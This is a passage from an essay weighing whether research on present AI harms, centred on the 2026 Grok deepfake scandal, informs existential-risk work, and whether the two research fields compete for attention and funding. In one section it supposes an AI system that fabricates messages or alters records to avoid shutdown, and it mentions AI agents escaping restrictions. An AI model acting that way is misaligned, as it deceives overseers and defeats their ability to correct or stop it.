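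1. Does the mechanism behind the harm persist or grow as AI becomes more capable?
2. Will the same companies and institutions make the decisions when AI is more dangerous?
3. Would the finding change a decision about advanced AI?
4. Would specialists in the harm do the work anyway?

A group should ask these questions about a particular study, because a topic such as deepfakes includes studies that differ too much to judge together. A study that could not change any decision about advanced AI fails, whatever its other merits. If specialists would do the study anyway, the group can read their results and spend the salary on something else. The answers about mechanisms and institutions are matters of degree, and they affect how much anyone should trust a lesson from present systems when applying it to later ones.

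ControlAI, a group that lobbies on extinction risk, has also campaigned against deepfakes. Whether such campaigns win political support is a separate question from what we can learn about extinction risk from deepfake research.

### What happened with Grok

The best-documented case to try the test on is the 2026 scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of Musk's social network, X, can ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph. xAI merged its image-editing tools into X in December 2025. Late that month, huge numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

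Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

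The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed about 65 per cent as sexualised, implying more than three million sexualised images in total. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted people in revealing clothing such as swimwear.

The center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from 101 images in that sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The category could include children in swimwear, so the estimate is not a count of illegal images. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, the center also couldn't tell whether a photograph was already sexualised before Grok altered it, or whether the person in it had consented.

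In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported, from internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees, some anonymous, that xAI had loosened its limits on sexual material to attract users. They also reported that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal images. X usually found child abuse material by comparing images with a database of known ones, so a newly made image would not automatically trigger a warning. Grok's average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72 per cent higher than in the same period of December.

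On 8 January, X made its first change by limiting image-making on the network to paying users. On 14 January, the company said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). But people could still make sexual content privately in Grok's app and on its website. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues, and it still made sexualised images, even after they warned it that the person did not consent, according to Gairola's *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (2026).

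Regulators noticed quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 26 January, the European Commission announced that it would examine, among other things, whether X had submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February (Branch, *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, 2026).

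Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). The inquiry found that the company had launched the tool without adequate protections or assessment (Junet, 2026, *Grok, X et xAI épinglés au Canada pour des deepfakes sexualisés*). In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. The company replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

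Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding nine months into its case, according to its latest update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine X up to 10 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue. The European case was also still open in early December.

### Deepfakes, question by question

Some of the mechanisms behind deepfake abuse will persist as AI improves. A developer that loses users by refusing their requests has a reason to refuse less often, and greater capability doesn't remove that reason. However, the pressure on xAI was unusual because many users wanted the harmful images, whereas very few customers want help making a pathogen. With more dangerous abilities, commercial pressure is more likely to make a company rush testing or loosen a filter that annoys legitimate biologists. The fact that managers ignored warnings is therefore better evidence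 about future systems than the decision to allow sexual content.

By contrast, victims struggle to get compensation because of the rules on damages and because anonymous abusers are hard to identify. These obstacles would be much the same even if AI never improved again.

The organisations that handle near-term harms may also handle worse dangers. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's safety team, whose job included stopping users from building cyberweapons, had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. A study of why xAI neglected warnings about images might therefore reveal something about how it handled the risk of hacking.

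But the organisations involved can change. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, has since bought xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. If governments took over the most advanced projects, as in one of Barnett and Scher's scenarios, evidence about a company competing for downloads would be less relevant. And Ofcom would probably not lead Britain's response to an AI system that had escaped human control.

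Companies' bargaining power over governments seems more likely to last. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall that when Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. A company may also have its own government's support. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that in September 2026 the American Justice Department backed X's attempt to overturn a separate European fine of €120 million. Governments would have even more reason to protect a company whose AI they considered vital to national security.

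A study can change a decision only if its possible results would lead to different choices. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, although Vergnolle argues that the law required X to assess it. A researcher could check whether other platforms also leave their riskiest products out of such reports. If they do, a legislature writing rules for dangerous AI models would have a reason to let a regulator decide what developers' risk reports must cover. If X is an exception, letting developers decide and penalising omissions might be enough.

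Before paying for a study of deepfakes to learn about existential risk, a group should check whether it could answer the same question by studying a case that is closer to that risk. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions resemble loss of control much more than deepfakes do. However, more data is available on deepfakes, and several regulators and courts can demand records from the company involved.

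Journalists and a nonprofit had estimated the number of Grok images within about three weeks, and Vergnolle examined the risk reports to see how well the Digital Services Act was working. A group concerned with advanced AI would add little by repeating this work. It might usefully compare how a company handles sexual images with how it handles hacking or biology, since specialists in image abuse have less reason to do so.

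The table applies the test to five possible studies. A "yes" in the last column counts against hiring someone.

| Study | Does the mechanism last? | Will the same institutions decide? | Could it change a decision about advanced AI? | Would specialists do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether developers keep safeguards that cost them users | Yes | Mostly | Yes, on whether to rely on voluntary promises | Partly |
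| Whether anyone can recall an openly released model | Yes | Partly | Yes, on whether to allow the release | Partly |
| Whether faked evidence slows officials in a crisis | Yes, and it may grow | Partly | Yes, on how officials check reports | Probably not |
| How courts should compensate victims | No | No | No | Yes |
| How to raise a detector's score on a standard test | Only briefly | No | Rarely | Yes |

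A study of compensation could teach something about existential risk if it examined whether large damages make developers more careful, which matters for any law that relies on liability. The Virginia and Oregon cases, for example, might eventually show whether they do. How much victims should receive would then be a side issue.

### Models that nobody can recall

X could restrict Grok within a day because Grok ran on computers that Musk's companies controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up that control. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and remove its safeguards.

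The European Union's ban on AI tools for making non-consensual sexual images shows how hard it can be to withdraw a harmful technology once it is in use. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explained that providers may sell AI systems in the EU only if the systems have adequate technical safeguards against making such material. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten largest websites offering such tools were still online on the first afternoon of the ban. The ten sites had received over 38 million visits in October.

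A count made on the first afternoon is weak evidence of what enforcement might achieve in a year. Even if the authorities closed every website, that wouldn't prove that anyone could recall a published model. A website has an address and usually an identifiable operator, so it is much easier to close than a file on someone's laptop is to find.

A researcher could instead follow an image model used to make deepfakes after the main hosting sites remove it, and measure how quickly copies reappear and how many people still use them. Doing this with a model that helped people make a pathogen would be too dangerous, so deepfakes provide evidence that would otherwise be hard to get.

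If 100,000 people had copies of a model and removal left only 1 per cent of them in use, that would be a great success against image abuse. But 1,000 people would still have the model, and if it could help them cause a pandemic, a single user might be enough to start one. A study with this result could therefore support removal as a remedy for deepfakes while strengthening the case against releasing more dangerous models at all.

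### Faked evidence in an emergency

Dafoe counted a decline in public reasoning among the ways AI might raise existential risk. Deepfakes could contribute to that decline, most dangerously in an emergency. If people believed false recordings or dismissed real ones, governments and the public might not agree on the facts in time to contain the danger.

Faked evidence can do this kind of damage without fooling anyone. Suppose officials hear a rumour that a laboratory has lost control of an AI system, and give it a 10 per cent chance of being true. Then a genuine video of engineers discussing the incident appears. If a real incident would produce such a video half the time, and if, when nothing had happened, someone would post a convincing fake only 1 per cent of the time, the officials should raise their estimate to about 85 per cent.

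If fakes were so easy to make that one would appear 20 per cent of the time when nothing had happened, the same genuine video should raise their estimate to only about 22 per cent. That might be too low to justify shutting down a large data centre, even though the incident is real.

The mechanism could also grow stronger as AI systems become more capable. A system trying to avoid shutdown might fabricate messages or alter the records that officials use to work out what happened. Faked evidence would then be part of the problem of losing control of AI.

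This argument is open to doubt because officials can check a video from the internet by telephoning the laboratory or sending inspectors. People may also adapt to fakes by demanding better proof, and general suspicion can protect them from a forged order or a false alarm. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on election deepfakes gives reason to be cautious about claims that deepfakes are already ruining public debate, but people usually have weeks to correct a false story during an election and might have only an hour in an emergency.

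The Grok scandal provides almost no evidence on this question. Users asked for the images in public, so other people could often see that they were fake. The images still harmed the people in them by humiliating them and taking away control over their likeness, not by making viewers believe something false.

A more useful study would put officials through a simulated AI incident with both real and fabricated evidence, then measure how long they took to act and how often they were wrong. If fakes delayed them by several hours, governments and AI companies would have a reason to set up authenticated channels before an incident. If officials ignored unverified recordings and did just as well, the money could go elsewhere. A general study of whether deepfakes reduce trust in the news would be much less relevant to existential risk, because many more steps separate its findings from a catastrophe.

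### From Grok to more dangerous systems

The Grok case is strong evidence that a leading developer can release a product with weak safeguards despite internal warnings, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the biggest AI companies typically placed strict limits on making or editing images of people, so xAI was an exception in at least some respects. But typical practice may not matter much when the possible harm is a catastrophe. If five companies can build a model capable of designing a pandemic virus and four guard theirs well, the fifth can still cause the disaster.

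The case also shows how slow enforcement can be after harm has occurred. Grok made millions of images in nine days, while Canada's commissioner took about five months to reach a conclusion and Ofcom took more than nine months. Vergnolle points out that child abuse material is more clearly illegal than other harmful content, so disputes over other harms may be even harder to resolve. Governments would probably act much faster if an AI system had killed thousands of people, but it would still be unwise to rely on a procedure that takes months when a harm might become irreversible within days. That supports checks before release, which are the part of the European investigation most clearly relevant to advanced AI.

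A gap in British law may be just as instructive. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service. The Online Safety Act mainly regulates what users share with each other or find through a search. It generally doesn't cover images a chatbot makes for one person in private, except that the service must check ages if the images are pornographic. Whether the law covers an image could therefore depend on where the user typed the request, even if the model and the image are the same.

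Lawmakers could make a similar mistake with advanced AI by regulating models only when companies release them. A company might use its most capable model internally for months before selling it, and the model could escape human control during that time. The British gap doesn't prove that other laws have this weakness, but it is a specific problem their drafters can check for.

The company's reason for changing course is less clear. In PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn said that xAI seemed to be adding safeguards gradually in response to regulatory and public pressure. The two kinds of pressure arrived within days of each other, so one case isn't enough to separate their effects. Researchers would need to compare several scandals to learn whether fines work better than bad publicity.

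Grok did what its users asked, posted the results where anyone could count them, and did not resist when the company restricted it. The case therefore can't help answer some questions about existential risk, such as whether people would notice an AI system that was deceiving them, or whether they could stop it.

The same limit probably applies to most present harms. Evidence about organisations and laws seems likely to carry over better than evidence about how a particular model behaves, since companies replace models within months while a law may stay in force for decades. There are exceptions, as xAI changed owner and name within a year, and some weaknesses in how models learn have persisted across many generations. But the general pattern gives a research group reason to study Ofcom's powers over deepfakes rather than the flaws in Grok's image filter.

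Regulators can also use a present harm to practise methods they will need later. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested Grok on X using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. An agency that has never tested an AI product would have to learn how during an emergency. However, Ofcom was testing a public product, and would need much deeper access to examine an unreleased model.

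### Hiring bias and chatbots used by children

Most studies of hiring bias would fail the test. A system trained on an employer's past decisions can copy the employer's prejudices. Such a system has learned something its developers did not intend, as the model in the coin game did, and that problem is likely to last. But researchers can study unintended goals more directly in advanced AI agents, and employment lawyers and statisticians already work on hiring bias.

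A narrower study of a near-term issue might teach something about existential risk. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers a particular tool. X's omission of Grok raises a worry about letting companies decide what to assess. If a study found that many employers interpret the New York law so as to avoid an audit, it would support that worry and could affect how legislators write audit requirements for developers of advanced AI.

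There is a better case that chatbot harm to minors teaches something about existential risk, because some of the companies involved also build the most capable models and the cause of the harm may grow stronger. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained xAI's instructions for Ani, an anime-style AI companion. The instructions told it to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. A company that measures success by how long people talk to a chatbot has a reason to make it hard to leave, and more capable systems may be better at keeping people talking.

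People could become so attached to an AI system that the company hesitates to turn it off in an emergency. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users objected, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. There was no emergency, so OpenAI lost little by restoring it. Studying how users' attachment affects such decisions might still help a government decide who should have the authority to order a shutdown. A study of how chatbots affect teenagers' sleep could be at least as valuable to families, but child psychologists are better qualified to do it, and it would teach little about controlling advanced AI.

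### A rule that almost any study can pass

These examples also show a weakness in the test, which is that researchers can pass it by describing their work differently. A study of compensation passes once its author rewrites it as a study of developers' liability, and a project to build a better deepfake detector passes as research on verifying evidence during an AI crisis. Someone who wanted to study hiring bias could probably pass the same way. Applicants know which words funders want to read and can use a language model to add them in seconds.

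Rewriting a proposal sometimes improves it. To check whether it has, a reviewer could ask what the researcher would do differently if existential risk didn't exist. If the interviews, data and final report would all stay the same, the connection to existential risk is superficial. The reviewer could also ask the researcher to list the possible results in advance, along with the decision each would support. If the researcher would recommend stricter regulation whatever the results, the findings wouldn't affect the decision.

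A stricter review can make the opposite mistake and reject useful work, because some lessons become visible only afterwards. In the summer of 2025, strict reviewers would probably have rejected a proposal to study image editing on X because it would have looked like ordinary work on content moderation. Few would have guessed that the subject would lead to evidence about a tiny safety team whose job included preventing cyberweapons.

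The group might not have lost much by rejecting it, since journalists uncovered the evidence anyway and anyone can now read it. But some information disappears if nobody collects it at the time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could estimate how many images Grok had made because it sampled them soon after they appeared. A researcher who started a year later might find that X had deleted many of them.

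A group could avoid some of these difficulties by reserving a fixed share of its budget for near-term work and requiring no connection to existential risk. Researchers would then have no reason to invent a connection, and the group might learn something unexpected. MacAskill makes a similar suggestion about how many people should work outside effective altruism's traditional causes. But nobody knows the right share. If one exploratory project in 20 were worth ten ordinary ones and the rest taught nothing, exploratory projects would be worth half as much as ordinary ones on average. If the rate were one in five, they would be worth twice as much.

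The size of the group matters too. A tenth of the budget pays for two people in a group of 20, but only about half a day a week in a group with one salary. That is enough time to read what deepfake specialists publish, but hardly enough for a serious study.

A written justification seems better for most decisions, because other people can check the reasoning and later compare it with what happened. A large group could also set aside a small share for exploratory projects. Any percentage would be a guess without a record of results, but the group could start with perhaps 5 or 10 per cent and, after several years, look at which projects had influenced a decision about advanced AI.

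A group that can hire only one person would have to rely on the written justification. A candidate who wanted to draft a deepfake law would struggle to write a convincing one. The same candidate might succeed by proposing to study how companies decide which products to leave out of their risk reports, with Grok as the first case and models capable of serious cyberattacks as the second.

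## Do the two kinds of research compete?

The two kinds of research compete when a research group has a single post to fill. Most applicants offer one kind or the other, so if the group hires a researcher who works on AI control, it can't hire one who works on deepfakes. A candidate who would study Grok alongside models capable of cyberattacks offers some of both for one salary.

It is harder to tell whether the two kinds of research compete across a whole society. The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its present harms. This concern predates ChatGPT, as Baum (2016) quoted Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford describing the focus on superintelligence as "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

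People who say that concern about existential risk draws attention away from present harms may mean that the public worries less about biased decisions after reading about extinction, that politicians write the wrong laws, or that foundations and universities move money and researchers away from present harms. Evidence about one of these claims doesn't settle the others, since the public could keep worrying about deepfakes even if every foundation stopped funding research on them.

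### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about the public in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't quietly adjust them to fit the results. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

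Each study had four groups. The first read five headlines, with short opening texts, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about AI's immediate harms, the third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Across the three studies, they asked participants whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

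The table shows how far the headlines about existential risk moved the average rating. The figures in brackets are p-values, which are low when chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted them because they had registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 69 tests would produce an average of three or four false alarms even if the headlines had no effect. A dash means the study has no comparable figure.

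| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
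| Likelihood of present harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. The average rating rose by 0.28, equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up by one point. Six of the seven ratings of present harm also rose, although only the rise in Study 1 was clear after the adjustment. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

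After reading about extinction, participants in Study 2 thought that present harms would matter less if they occurred, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. This was the only decrease, and it is some evidence against the claim in the paper's title. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is almost exactly as strong as evidence as 0.049 would have been.

Study 3 measured the impact rating again, with more people, and it rose slightly. Judging by the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Chance alone would seldom produce two results that far apart, though one such pair among so many outcomes isn't very surprising. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and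 each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them. Repeating Study 3 in Britain would be a fairly cheap way to check whether nationality mattered.

In Study 3, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Concern about present harms was therefore already high, and a few alarming headlines did little to reduce it.

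This is good evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they read about last. But participants saw one set of headlines on one occasion, and people who hear about extinction every week for years might react differently. Participants could also rate both problems highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly think the experiments weigh against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leave open whether talk of existential risk affects political agendas, funding and expertise. Whether either kind of headline would lead anyone to act is a separate question.

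### Political attention

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs critics' usual political argument, which is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. The paper examines whether each supposed effect has occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

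Swoboda and colleagues find the causal claims especially weak. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both this growth and the increased worry about extinction. If so, investment would have grown even if no one had mentioned extinction.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. There is also evidence from 2023 that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or increased while existential risk was in the news.

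These examples refute the claim that politicians stopped caring about present harms. They can't show that nothing was lost, because nobody knows what Newsom or Biden would have done if the public debate had never turned to extinction. Search data is even weaker evidence, since it measures public curiosity rather than how officials spend their time. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. That interest makes agreement from the other side more valuable, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

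Arvind Narayanan has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's influence on policy since Biden's executive order on AI, although they have generally been unwilling to work together.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about present harms might want a law requiring developers to remove biased and toxic material from their training data. Someone worried about losing control of AI might think the law would do nothing to prevent that, and want officials to spend their time on something else.

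The complaint is stronger when it concerns international meetings. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue that Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes. They call the result a "visibility gap" between those risks and the harms AI was already causing. To show what such agendas leave out, they reviewed 167 papers published up to 2023 and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to the exploitation of workers and natural resources.

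The review shows that researchers had documented many harms a summit could have discussed, but it doesn't measure how much time each summit gave them, or whether they would have received more if nobody had raised extinction. Swoboda and colleagues defend the British summit's emphasis by comparing it to climate summits, which give global warming priority over more local problems such as air pollution. That defence works well for harms a single country can fix by itself, such as biased parole software, but badly for others on the list that cross borders. A company in one country can hire poorly paid workers in another to label disturbing material, and the carbon dioxide from its data centres affects everyone.

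*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) contrasts reports on AI safety that largely neglect bias with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which gives detailed guidance on fairness but doesn't address long-term catastrophic risks.

In a clearer case of a topic losing its place, the British government dropped bias from its AI institute's work in 2025. This shows that an organisation with a limited budget can stop working on one harm to work on another. But bias gave way partly to another present harm, AI-made images of child abuse, so the case gives little support to the claim that fear of extinction was responsible.

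### Money

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a common complaint among people who work on present harms that existential risk draws away funding, students and influential posts. It adds that some people on the other side dispute that there is any imbalance.

The imbalance is now hard to deny, at least in philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking or giving grants, lists 13 funders of AI safety, with figures that add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passed it to another. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $409 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments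 of $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and Manifund reports $351 million for the same work in 2025.

The nearest counterpart on the other side is Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mellon. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* describes a five-year programme, which averages $100 million a year, or about an eighteenth of Manifund's total for 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reported the first pooled grants in May. They included $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works.

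The ratio of eighteen to one is only a rough guide to the imbalance. Neither total includes research that universities, governments or companies pay for themselves, and Humanity AI isn't the only source of grants for work on present harms. The categories also overlap. Manifund counts $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation as AI safety funding, but the foundation's programme includes work on AI's effects on young people. Humanity AI also supports journalism and education.

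Even an exact ratio wouldn't show that one kind of work had taken money from the other, because that depends on what donors would otherwise have done. Coefficient Giving makes grants in about a dozen areas. If it had never heard of existential risk from AI, it might have spent the money on malaria nets rather than research on biased hiring. Funding for work on present harms also continued after the public warnings about extinction in early 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021, then $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Such grants might still have grown faster without the warnings.

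The two kinds of research seem most likely to compete directly when one budget covers both. The OpenAI Foundation has to divide its programme between biological defences, cyber-defences, and the safety of models and young people, so a larger grant for one probably means less for the others. The same is true of a university department with one post to fill.

The largest funder may be shorter of staff time than of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from inside Coefficient Giving, explains that the organisation closed a call for proposals because its staff needed the time to develop strategy and recruit people for neglected projects. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 full-time staff work on Coefficient Giving's AI grants, so each is responsible for an average of about $13 million a year. If Coefficient Giving started accepting proposals on deepfake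 law, the grants might be small, but somebody would have to learn enough about the subject to tell good proposals from bad ones. That could delay a much larger grant for work on control.

### Researchers

Roytburg and Miller provide the best data on how far the two research communities have separated. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Their safety category includes existential risk but also more ordinary technical problems, such as models that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Their ethics category covers subjects such as fairness, accountability and transparency. Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

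Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of co-author links joined people in the same category. Roytburg and Miller also found that chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 per cent of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author. When they assigned the labels at random, the figure was 21.5 per cent, so the two communities are more separate than chance would make them, though not enormously.

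Their claim that a few people hold the two communities together is less convincing. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors appeared on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the two sides, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when labels were assigned at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a general feature of these networks, in which a few people write papers with many others. The division between authors is also less sharp than the headline figure suggests, since just over half of those with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields.

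Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship rather than citations, which they consider a noisier signal, so their results don't show how much each community reads the other's work. A lawyer, for example, could use a technical paper on inspecting a model's inner workings without meeting the people who wrote it.

Separation between the two fields also doesn't prove that they compete. Dentists and heart surgeons rarely write papers together, but they don't compete for the same jobs. Specialists in discrimination law and in computer chips may compete very little, because few of them could do the other's work. Each field is more likely to lose students to the other, since students can still train for either. MacAskill's observation that fellowships already train many people for technical safety fits that worry, but it doesn't show what those people would have studied otherwise.

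None of this evidence settles whether research on existential risk has reduced research on present harms. To find out, someone would have to follow individual funders, departments and students over several years. For instance, a researcher could check whether universities that opened AI safety centres later hired fewer people to work on AI ethics than similar universities without such centres.

### What each side could learn from the other

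Competition between the two kinds of research would matter less if work on one problem also helped with the other. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that such work often does help with both, and that dividing the debate into two camps is a mistake. They say people concerned with the long term should follow present issues because the policies, research directions and collaborations that develop now could affect outcomes much later. They also say people concerned with the short term could use forecasts and contingency plans from those focused on the long term.

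New York's audits of hiring tools could inform a later law on more dangerous models. Forecasts of what AI agents will be able to do in two years could also help an employment lawyer prepare for the next kind of hiring tool.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument is a strong reason for researchers to read each other's work, which takes a few hours a month, but a much weaker reason to fund it. If a study of hiring audits did a tenth as much for the control of advanced AI as a study devoted to control, a group that cared only about control would need to fund ten hiring-audit studies to get the benefit of one control study. The argument establishes that the benefit is more than zero, but a funder also needs to know how large it is.

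### Supporting one policy for different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose a form of cooperation that doesn't require either side to change its priorities. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people support the same practical measure while leaving their deeper disagreement unresolved. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries could support without agreeing on where rights come from.

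Stix and Maas suggest four areas where this might work for AI:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from disinformation
- limits on technology that manipulates people's behaviour

Researchers focused on near-term harms, for example, may worry about disinformation because of the next election, while those focused on existential outcomes fear that a society unable to agree on facts couldn't respond to a catastrophe.

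They also fear that if the two communities quarrel in public, policymakers may start to treat them as rival interest groups and listen to neither. Their historical evidence is suggestive but thin. They describe nanotechnology in the early 2000s, where a public dispute between leading scientists may have reduced the field's political influence. They contrast it with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set standards for altering DNA, and with the scientists whose agreement on specific goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Three selected cases can't show how often unity succeeds, and governments had their own reasons to sign the missile treaty.

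For example, suppose the deepfake researcher and the control researcher work for different groups, and both want a law requiring outside experts to test AI models before companies release them. The deepfake researcher wants to prevent another Grok scandal. The control researcher wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or escape human control. Neither has to convince the other, and a legislator hears one request instead of two competing ones.

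The conflict starts when someone drafts the bill. A rule that covers only models trained with a great deal of computing power would include the most capable systems but miss many of the small image tools that people use to make deepfakes. The two researchers could solve that by proposing a rule that covers both. But suppose that each year the testing agency can afford 20 tests, and companies release 10 highly capable models and 200 image tools. If the agency tests every highly capable model, it can test only one image tool in 20. If tests of the capable models cost twice as much as expected, it will have no money left to test image tools.

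At that point, the researchers have to discuss how bad and how likely each harm is, which they had agreed to leave aside. Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out in advance where they end. The researchers could avoid this dispute by asking only that companies test their models responsibly, but Stix and Maas consider such a vague principle the worst outcome. It would commit companies to almost nothing and make the disagreement harder to discuss.

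An early agreement can also prevent people from finding a better policy. If the two researchers had argued longer, they might have noticed that deepfake victims would gain more from a right to sue the developer, which needs no testing agency. The agency could then have spent its whole budget on the most capable models, and both researchers would have been better off.

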